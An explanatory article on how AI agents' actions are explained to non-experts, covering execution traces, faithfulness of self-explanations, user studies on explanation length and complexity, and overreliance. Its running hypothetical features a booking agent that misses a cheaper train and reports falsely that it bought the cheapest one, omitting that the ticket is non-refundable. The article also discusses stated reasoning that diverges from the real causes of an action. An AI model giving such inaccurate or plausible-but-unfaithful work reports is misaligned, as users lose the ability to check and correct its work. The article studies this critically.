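# Explaining AI agents' actions to non-experts, and the limits of self-explanation

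## What it means to explain an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or code. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including the commands that operate the tools. People use agents to write software, fill in forms, compare products and make bookings. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

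Explaining an agent's action means telling a person what the agent did and why, in a form that helps them accept the work or correct it. The explanation may come from the agent, separate software or a human who has read the logs. Research on such explanations belongs to explainable AI, a field that for the past decade has dealt mostly with systems that give a single answer. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation lists the facts about the applicant that most influenced the decision.

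Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an agent to book the cheapest train to London on Friday that arrives before noon. The agent opens a ticket site, enters the cities and date, and reads the results. The site lists only direct trains by default, and the agent doesn't change the setting. It picks the 8:15 at £62, asks her to confirm the payment, pays, and reports that it has booked the cheapest train arriving before noon. A train with one change would have cost £41 and arrived at 11:30. The £62 ticket is also non-refundable, which the agent doesn't mention in its report.

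### One prediction and a chain of actions

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference between the loan and the ticket formally. They write a single prediction as y = f(x): the model f takes an input x, such as a loan application, and returns an output y. An explanation has to show which parts of x moved y, and standard methods such as LIME and SHAP do this by giving each part of the input a score. An agent's run is a sequence:

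τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is what it then observes. When the agent presses "search" on the ticket site, the state includes the date and the noon limit, the action is the click, and the observation is the list of trains. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the whole sequence. In the Leeds booking, every click worked, but the traveller did not get what she asked for.

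Errors early in a sequence also affect later steps. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper on the design of agent interfaces, points out that uncertainty can build up at each decision point. If the agent had entered the wrong Friday at the start, it could have carried out every later step correctly and still bought a useless ticket.

A user's request often leaves many decisions open. The traveller did not mention changes or refunds, so the agent had to decide on both or leave them to the website's default. An agent can also stop and ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

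An explanation may also need to cover what the agent did not do. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The car could have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. Someone who asks why it braked hard usually wants to know why it did not do one of those things. A list of the agent's actions is little help in answering that question. The log of the train booking, for example, has no entry for the £41 train, because the agent never saw it.

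Finally, actions change the world, sometimes in ways that are hard to undo. A traveller cannot easily take back a payment, for example, whereas a bank can run its loan model again. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company used its own model to make that estimate, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. One task can involve dozens of calls, so the share of tasks with at least one irreversible step may well be higher.

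Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether the older methods carry over to agents. On a classification task, LIME and SHAP ranked the input features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical order). On two sets of agent tasks, one of them airline customer service, the same methods could show which broad traits went along with success over many runs, but not reliably which requirement a particular failed run had violated. The team then had a language model check the record of each run against a list of requirements, without knowing how the run had ended. The model did locate faults. One of them, a mismatch between the agent's running picture of the task and the real situation, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and Chaduvula and colleagues report that it came with a 49% drop in the probability of success. The experiment supports the claim that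 records contain the evidence of a fault, but because a model read them, it doesn't show whether a layperson would find that evidence.

### What, why, and whether it is right

The traveller might ask three questions about her ticket: what the agent did, why it did that, and whether the result is right. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

The receipt shows what happened. The agent bought a non-refundable ticket for the 8:15 train and paid £62. She can be certain of all of this without knowing that a cheaper train existed.

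"Why" is more ambiguous, because it can refer to several levels of the same behaviour. Montese uses a "ladder of intentions", which goes from a single action to the plan it served, then to the priorities behind the plan. For the ticket, the questions would be why the agent clicked on the 8:15, why it searched only direct trains, and whether it put convenience ahead of price. People tend to explain one another's behaviour by intentions, and they do the same with machines. Montese's own method uses observed driving to estimate the probability that a car will achieve a given aim, and treats this probability as the strength of the intention. She acknowledges that the probability reflects both how far the car's choices favour the aim and how easy the road makes it to achieve. She also doubts that the approach would work for agents that contain language models, and leaves open whether their purposes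 can always be explained reliably.

Suppose the agent had told the traveller its true reason, that it took the lowest price from a list of direct trains. She would have grounds for suspicion, but she would still have to look up the other trains, which she could have done without asking for a reason. A correct result can also come from a bad process. If no cheaper train had run that Friday, the same careless search would have found the right ticket, and she would have had no warning that the next booking might go wrong. Whether the result is right also depends on facts about her that the agent may lack, such as whether she thinks £21 is a fair price for not changing trains.

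### From the action to the reader's decision

A user decides what to do based on their understanding of an explanation, which is drawn from a record of the agent's action. Problems can arise in the record, the explanation, or the user's understanding.

The record may have gaps. The trace is the part that a user sees, such as actions, summaries and screenshots, but even the full log may omit a good deal. One example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the compliance logs for business customers included conversations but not individual agent actions, such as using the virtual computer or sending requests to apps. Some gaps are deliberate. To protect passwords, the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser.

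An explanation of an agent's action may not match the record of what it did, or may add reasons that no record can confirm. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. A post-hoc explanation is one written afterward, whether by the model or by someone else. Many models also generate text before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Chaduvula and colleagues regard these traces as necessary but insufficient, because they are self-reported and can diverge from what caused the behaviour. They recommend showing each stated intention beside the action and the tool's output, and pointing out any difference between what the agent said and what it did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a similar approach for ordinary users, in which software turns the log first into a structured step-by-step report and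 then into a short narrative, so that an auditor can compare the two.

Such comparisons work well for claims about actions. The log can show whether the agent paid £62, but it cannot show in the same way that the agent chose the 8:15 to leave the traveller some spare time. An agent's account of what it did and achieved, usually given at the end of a task, is called a work report, and it is accurate or inaccurate. Stated reasons are called faithful when they match what drove the choice. Researchers have to test this indirectly, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the stated reasons would predict.

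An explanation is plausible when it sounds convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "I chose the 8:15 to leave you some time before noon" is plausible, but the agent could write this even if it had taken the first train on the page. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. They also note that a faithful explanation can be too technical for the person who has to act on it.

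Whether an explanation sounds convincing depends on what the reader knows. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. That doctor may know nothing about AI, so "non-expert" can mean someone who lacks knowledge of AI, of the task's subject, or of both. These groups make different mistakes. A commuter who takes the Leeds train every week would ask about fares for journeys with a change, but might assume that the agent's stated reason shows how it actually made its choice. A machine-learning engineer on a first visit to Britain would distrust the stated reason but not think to ask about those fares.

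Finally, the user's decision can fail. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A high rate of correct decisions does not prove that a user is checking the outputs. If an agent gets 19 out of 20 bookings right, a user who approves them all unread will decide correctly 95% of the time and catch no errors. A decision can also come too late, as it would if the traveller discovered the £41 train after buying a non-refundable ticket.

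### What users see today

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 for long tasks across apps and files, shows most of the kinds of account of an agent's actions now in use. Users can follow its progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). For web tasks, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation. Desktop app users can watch more directly, in a browser where they and ChatGPT see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

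Lists of steps and live views mainly help show what the agent did, if somebody reads them. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* criticised the step-by-step display in the old ChatGPT agent mode for showing more steps than users could review, which might make them less willing to oversee the work at all. This criticism is the paper's judgement of the design, not a measurement of users.

When users want to know why an agent did something, the largest companies rarely show them the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide states that its models' reasoning text is not visible through the API, which other companies use to build products on those models. Developers have been able to request a summary, and a reply to JD42 in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes documentation that lists "concise" and "detailed" versions. According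 to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models even this is hidden unless they ask for it. A test feature returns short progress updates between tool calls, such as a sentence on what the agent has just confirmed and which file it will edit next. A person who reads Claude's "thinking" in an app is therefore reading one model's summary of another's text, and that text may itself not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. Anthropic maintains that the summaries preserve the key ideas.

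Approval requests let the user decide before the agent acts. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment, such as a booking or a payment. For actions in connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible replies: deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions from now on, and, in some cases, always allow. Such a request would have shown the traveller a train, a time and a price, and she could have refused it. But it would not necessarily have shown her the trains the agent had skipped.

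Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. The programmer Simon Willison calls this confirmation fatigue, and he thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users tend to move away from this as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable reading, but these users were mostly doing software work and could recognise problems in it.

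At the end of a task, the user receives the finished work, often with a work report. The makers largely leave it to the user to judge whether the result is right. On its cloud browser page, OpenAI tells people to check the result and its sources before relying on it. In its teaching material for ChatGPT Work users, it also tells them to check assumptions, calculations and proposed actions. The advice is sound, but following it requires the ability to recognise a weak source or a doubtful assumption, which people new to a subject often lack.

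## What non-experts need from an explanation

OpenAI's advice to check an agent's sources and assumptions doesn't specify what the agent would have to tell a newcomer to make such a check possible. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain things to one another. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and argued that explanations of AI should build on their findings. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. But the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a layperson.

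### How people explain things to one another

Miller's most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened, such as why the self-driving car braked hard, usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, though they may not mention the alternative. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but not if it was to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat was also a reason to do that.

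An answer about the Leeds booking can fail in the same way. If the traveller asks why the agent chose the 8:15, "because it arrives before noon" explains why it didn't choose an afternoon train, but not why it didn't choose the £41 train, which also arrives before noon. The useful answer is that the agent searched only direct trains.

A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A full account of why it labels a picture "beetle" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. An explanation of why the label is "beetle" and not "spider" only has to mention the six legs.

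Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, don't accept that every such question has a foil. They hold that people who ask out of curiosity want an unbroken account of how something came about, and that contrasts matter when something unexpected happens. But newcomers often don't know what to expect. The traveller has no reason to find £62 odd, so she won't ask about a cheaper train, and a good explanation would have to bring it up. Miller suggests that systems could infer the foil from what is abnormal in a situation, or even from a user's gaze and gestures. This may work when the user is puzzled, but the traveller wasn't, so it would not have helped her.

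Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect a complete list of causes, which may be endless, and are good at picking out one or two. According to research Miller cites, they find explanations with fewer causes more believable and more valuable. This is convenient for an agent's designer, but people could also easily believe a short reason that leaves out the search setting. Miller also found that probabilities help people less than causes do. "Most travellers prefer direct trains" would not explain why the agent ignored the other trains.

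On this view, a list of an agent's steps is not an explanation. Miller distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it, and thinks that laypeople cannot be expected to interpret a chain of causes for most AI models, however a designer presents it. This may be too pessimistic for an agent that uses a browser, because a user who has bought train tickets online knows what searching, choosing and paying look like, though she would still have to work out which steps mattered.

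People explain behaviour by intentions, so an explanation can describe an agent's goals and beliefs instead of its mechanics. Montese illustrates this with her self-driving car. In her explanation, the car intended to change lane and stay safe, and believed it could do both. When it detected another vehicle close by, it put safety first and stopped. A passenger could follow this without knowing anything about sensors, although Montese did not test it on passengers.

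Finally, Miller treats explanation as a conversation. In his example, a user asks the arthropod program why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", and the program points to the eight legs. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to its training examples. She then objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and it replies that it classifies only arthropods. The program has to draw on the picture, the training data and its own purpose to answer her. An explanation written in advance would probably not cover all of this, and few users would want to read one that did.

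Miller notes that an explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand. He allows that an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. That would be a poor principle for an agent asking for permission to spend someone's money.

### A log entry in plain words

Suppose that the log of the Leeds booking contains this line, written just before the agent asks the traveller to confirm the payment:

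`search LDS-KGX Fri arr<12:00 direct=1(default) n=6; sort price asc; select #1 dep 08:15 GBP62.00 nonref`

An explanation that follows Miller's findings could take four sentences.

| What the traveller reads | The part of the log behind it |
|---|---|
| "I've picked the 8:15 from Leeds on Friday, which costs £62." | `select #1 dep 08:15 GBP62.00` |
| "You asked for the cheapest train that arrives before noon, and this is the cheapest direct one." | `arr<12:00`, `sort price asc` |
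| "I haven't looked at journeys with a change, which can be cheaper, because the site leaves them out unless you ask." | `direct=1(default)` |
| "You can't get a refund on this ticket, so shall I check the other trains before you pay?" | `nonref` |

The first sentence states what the agent is about to buy. The second starts from the traveller's goal and needs the word "direct", without which it would repeat the false claim the agent made in its report.

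The sentence about journeys with a change gives her the foil, an alternative she could not have thought of herself. She would probably have missed it in a literal translation of the log, because "direct: yes" looks like a feature of the ticket, not a limit on the search. The question at the end lets her reply while she can still change the outcome. The explanation leaves out the station codes, the number of results and the sorting command because none of them affects her decision.

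Plain language is only a small part of this rewriting. It also depends on a log that records a setting the agent never touched, which a log of clicks alone would omit. Whoever writes the explanation has to know something about trains, because the log doesn't show that journeys with a change can be cheaper.

### What spectators of a game preferred

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues used the arcade game Frogger, in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river, to study what they call rationales. These are reasons in everyday language that sound like what a person would say in the same situation. The researchers acknowledge that a rationale does not necessarily reveal how the agent made its decision. Their study built on an earlier stage of the project, described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020). In that stage, twelve players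 supplied 225 pairs of moves and reasons, the team wrote rules that produced similar reasons, and 53 people watched videos of three agents that explained their moves in different styles.

For the 2019 study, 60 people recruited online played the game and explained each move aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move while software transcribed their words, and players could correct the text. The team then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these moves and reasons. The network turns a game position and a move into a reason, much as translation software turns one language into another.

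The "focused-view" version of the network received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, while the "complete-view" version received the whole board. For a move backwards, the focused version produced "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete version's explanation was that the middle log would not arrive in time and that the logs had to line up before the frog could jump across all three.

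In the first experiment, 128 new participants, nearly all from the United States, watched videos of five moves. Each move came with three reasons: a generated one, one the researchers had chosen as the best by a human player, and one picked at random from the players' comments. Participants rated how far each reason gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. They rated the reasons from both versions of the network above the random comments and below the best human reasons. As Ehsan and colleagues concede, random comments are a weak baseline, and beating them shows little more than that the generated reasons were not nonsense.

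The second experiment asked 65 other people to compare the two versions directly. They said, by 48 to 15, that the complete version gave them more confidence in the agent. They also preferred it by 46 to 17 for a robot companion that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected but not wrong. Many felt that the complete version showed planning, and some forgave its clumsy grammar (in one example the network wrote "laws" for "logs"). One reason people gave for liking the focused version was that errors would be easier to find one step at a time.

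These results show which explanations people liked, but not whether the explanations helped them check the agent. One participant expected that knowing the agent's plans would help with catching mistakes earlier, which is plausible, but nobody had to spot a bad move or predict the next one. The robot companion was imaginary, and the moves in the videos came from human players. The network added its reasons afterwards, so no machine had made the decisions that participants felt they understood. The preference for the complete version is still useful to designers, since people may ignore explanations they dislike, but it doesn't show whether more detail helps people find errors.

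### Developers writing for patients and nurses

The network in the Frogger study learned from the way ordinary players talk, but in most products developers decide what users read, and they seldom have training in explaining things to laypeople. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers write such explanations and whether a written policy helps.

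The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some professional or research experience, and 29% had already worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The device grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Participants had to explain both the device in general, as a handbook for nurses might, and a single result, as a patient's handout might. Before the task, they had lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques, which only briefly covered what different readers need.

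In the first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy and assessed their own compliance. The policy was either a single sentence or a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave its purpose as good collaboration between people and AI, others as the dignity of individuals, and the rest gave none. In the second experiment, 70 participants received the detailed version, and their grade depended on following it. That version required plain language for readers without training, at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13).

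Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of all solutions would probably be inscrutable to readers without expertise in machine learning. Almost half of the explanations for patients showed an eye with highlighted areas but did not say what the highlighting meant. Others used terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a model's correct and incorrect answers. The researchers also found three other kinds of failure:

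- About 7% of the explanations for patients and 12% of those for nurses would have defeated even an expert, or were technically wrong. One participant printed an array of numbers for the top row of pixels in the picture.
- In 22% of the explanations for patients, the text relied on medical terms such as "neovascularization" without explaining them.
- Some 66% of participants ignored the situation in which people would use the device. Few told patients what the result meant for them or what to do next.

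The policy's wording made almost no difference. Grading made participants follow more of the rules, but the only failure it reduced by a statistically significant amount was neglecting the wider situation. Only four explanations for patients met the reading level, and no participant met it in both texts. In the first experiment, many participants claimed to have complied when they clearly had not.

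A few did well. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described it in a sentence as the growth of abnormal blood vessels that can lead to blindness, and urged them to see an eye specialist. Even the good solutions contained much more than the clinicians the researchers consulted would have wanted. Those clinicians would usually give the result, the personal data used, the next step and a contact for questions.

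The 88% is the researchers' own judgement, as no patient or nurse read the explanations. The researchers first interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and they admit that their background may have made them harsher than ordinary users would be. Patients might also have misread explanations that the researchers judged acceptable.

Unlike with this device, a language model usually writes an agent's explanation. It can write plainly, so jargon may be less of a problem, but the explanation could easily still neglect the reader's situation. For example, an agent that reports "booked: 8:15, £62" uses simple English but doesn't tell the traveller that she can't get a refund.

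### The legal standard

European law already requires some explanations to be intelligible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). Article 12 requires organisations to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and lawyers have argued over its legal force. State and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision implies a right to an explanation, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand.

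Neither the regulation nor the official guidance specifies what form such an explanation must take. The guidance does say that a lender who refuses a loan because of a credit score must be able to explain the score and the reasons behind it. State and colleagues tested explanations of this sort on experts in AI and the law. Nine completed a questionnaire about an imaginary credit decision, and six gave interviews. They found the explanations, which came from standard techniques including SHAP, hard to understand and lacking in information. Their judgments of whether an explanation met the GDPR depended closely on how much it would help the applicant exercise her rights. A group this small cannot settle what the law requires, but the experts' difficulties suggest that bank customers would struggle too.

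In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on another credit-scoring case, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which did not involve agents. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separately gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. Such rules might well cover an agent that rejected job applicants, but almost certainly not one that overspent £21 on a train ticket. For most everyday tasks, the quality of an agent's explanations is therefore up to its maker.

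### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can satisfy its reader without being understood correctly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether text written by a language model makes technical charts clearer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations for seven charts, each of which explained the output of a prediction model for a task such as judging credit risk or finding defects in circuit boards. In August 2026, 128 people recruited online saw each chart twice, once with the text and once without, in an order that varied between participants.

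After each chart, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement about trust in the model's prediction, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With the text, average agreement rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave slightly larger gains.

About 95% of the participants used AI at least weekly, and 59% said they used tools for explaining AI models at least weekly. Those who used such tools less often gained more from the text, which suggests that it may help laypeople most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were much the same as the full group's.

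Almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand what the charts showed, or that a logical-sounding account may have given them an illusion of understanding. The experiment did not test comprehension, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct. Truss and colleagues recommend including comprehension checks and error-detection tasks in future evaluations, especially where the stakes are high.

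The text may not have worked by explanation alone. The researchers had instructed the model to present each chart as a decision-support tool and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit boards ended with the result of an earlier study, in which such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a recommendation, and it could raise trust even in a reader who had understood nothing else. Readers' sense of understanding also rose more for this chart than for any other.

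Testing a reader's understanding requires a question they could get wrong. After reading the agent's report, the traveller from Leeds might well agree that she understood how it had chosen her train. Asking her whether the agent had included trains with a change in its comparison would test that.

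## When an explanation is too long or too detailed

The Leeds traveller could learn from a full log that the agent had left out journeys with a change of train, but she would have to find one entry among many and work out what it meant. How hard that is depends on the log's length, how many of its ideas are new to her, how often the same terms recur, and how much she must remember from one line to the next.

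### What slows readers down

Researchers at Harvard and Google measured these effects in two sets of experiments. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the first set. The researchers recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants read about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each question gave an alien's circumstances, a set of rules describing its tastes, and a meal that a computer had supposedly recommended. Participants had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. A medical version used symptoms and drugs instead.

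One rule might be that an alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables. "Sad" is then a new concept, which the reader has to work out from the first rule and use in the second. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the number of items in a rule's outcome, the number of new concepts (1 to 5), and how often the alien's circumstances appeared in the rules. They also compared naming a concept with writing out its meaning wherever it applied.

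Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, used much the same design with 900 recruits and added two kinds of question. Participants also had to predict the recommendation themselves and say whether changing one circumstance would change the answer. The analysis included 367 of the recruits, and nearly all the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions.

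The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. The two figures in each cell come from the food and medical versions.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more item in the outcome | 1.3 and 1.7 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
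| A named concept instead of its written-out meaning | 15.3 and 11.8 | 7.9 and 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a term | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

New concepts slowed readers more than extra lines did. Repetition slowed them only a little, and in the second study its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the first study, it tended to fall a little as the rules got longer, and it may have risen with the number of new concepts, perhaps because people read difficult text more carefully. In the second, no type of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Satisfaction fell as the time taken rose. Participants in the first study rated ten-line rules about 1.4 points lower than two-line rules on a ten-point scale, and those in the second found more complex rules harder to use.

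Complexity may still reduce accuracy despite these results. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty would show up as slower answers. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people under time pressure preferred to guess, and someone booking a train during a lunch break may well do the same. The researchers also used practice questions to exclude people who struggled with the rules, and more than 60% of those who remained in the second study had a degree. The excluded people may be closer to the average user of an agent.

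Both teams were surprised that named concepts slowed people down. A name makes each rule shorter, but the reader has to look up what it means. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that a familiar group counts as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who knows those agencies. Lage and colleagues leave open whether names would help once readers knew them well. An agent's report to a newcomer should therefore probably say "a ticket you can get a refund on" each time, rather than define "flexible fare" once and rely on it.

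Layout matters too. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the second study, adds that in pilot tests the rules seemed easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs, and that coloured terms helped people find the relevant ones.

### Explanations that are too thin

Shortening an explanation can also make it worse. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built a music recommender and tested it on 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and received paper sheets explaining the choices.

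The researchers varied how sound and how complete the sheets were. They called a sheet sound if what it said about the program was true, and complete if it covered the whole program. The program judged each song by combining 100 small models of features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest sheets showed a sample of those models, while the least sound reduced the choice to a single feature. The most complete sheets added an overview of the method, the program's certainty, and all 15 listeners whose tastes it had used.

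Three of the four highest scores for understanding came from people with the soundest and most complete sheets, while most of those with the middling version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the soundest and most complete version to overwhelm people and a middling version to work best. Some of the worst scores also came from people whose sheets were sound but left a lot out. The three people who trusted their sheets least had all received the single-feature version. One of them could not understand why it repeatedly mentioned loudness and nothing else.

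Every participant had a sheet listing all the information the program used, yet each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Similarly, a traveller could read that the agent compared six trains and assume that there were no others.

The study had only four or five people per version, so the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. Participants also had unusually good conditions for reading, since sessions lasted up to two hours and a researcher asked after every song why the program had chosen it. The results suggest that laypeople can cope with a detailed explanation if they study it, but nobody asks an agent's users such questions, and they can skip the text.

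### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to study an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, though not always consciously. A user can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or check the answer using the explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking becomes attractive when it is much easier than doing the task and the user has something to gain from being right.

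Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

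The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of three sizes. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The drawn route made no difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze alone took the most work. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too. Their theory predicts that explanations help more as tasks get harder, but not how hard a task must be before they start to help.

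In other studies, the team made explanations easier or harder to check. One version gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", and readers had to trace it on the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for correct ones.

Anyone can recognise a line through a wall as an error, but the Leeds booking had no such visible fault. Newcomers have to put effort into finding out what a mistake would look like as part of checking, and a short, clear explanation may not reduce that effort at all.

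A rough calculation shows how these costs and benefits work. Suppose that an agent orders parts for a small bicycle shop in Denver. One order in ten is wrong, and a wrong order costs the owner $50. Before the order goes out, she can read an explanation that lets her catch half of the errors. On average, reading it saves her

0.10 × $50 × 0.5 = $2.50 per order.

If she values her time at $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, the saving pays for five minutes of reading. In general, checking is worthwhile when

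p × L × c > w × t

where p is the chance of an error, L the loss it causes, c the share of errors that the reader catches, w the value of a minute of her time, and t the number of minutes she spends.

The owner might have a choice of three explanations. The times and shares in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Reading time | Errors caught | Saving | Cost of time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
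| One sentence | 30 seconds | 10% | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 gain |
| Half a page | 2 minutes | 50% | $2.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 gain |
| Full log | 15 minutes | 80% | $4.00 | $7.50 | $3.50 loss |

Users catch the most errors by reading the log, but it isn't worth reading for a $50 order. For a $5,000 order with the same error rate, reading it would save $400, which easily justifies the 15 minutes. The right length therefore depends on the stakes, so a standard report will be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

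Reading the explanation is also less worthwhile when the agent makes fewer errors. If the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, reading the half-page would save only 50 cents on average, which is less than two minutes of the owner's time is worth. The owner could reasonably stop reading, although one order in 50 would still be wrong.

### How detail affects confidence

The owner can make this calculation only if she roughly knows the error rate, and readers of AI explanations tend to be too optimistic. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with how often the answers were right. People could not tell from the models' standard explanations which answers were likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, they mainly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' own confidence, which these explanations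 did not show, was a much better guide. If the shop owner believes that the agent gets 2% of orders wrong when the true figure is 10%, she will stop reading too soon.

Extra detail may add to this false confidence. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan of software that advises clinicians. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance, while short or absent ones avoided overreliance but lowered trust. People can take a long account as evidence of careful work without checking it.

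In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people planned meals for diabetes with an AI's help. The 18 who received text explanations rated the system as more reliable after the session than before it (5.6 against 4.7 on average), but also as more complex (5.8 against 5.1). Their trust did not rise. They answered 20 questions between the two ratings, so some of the change may come from practice with the system rather than from the text.

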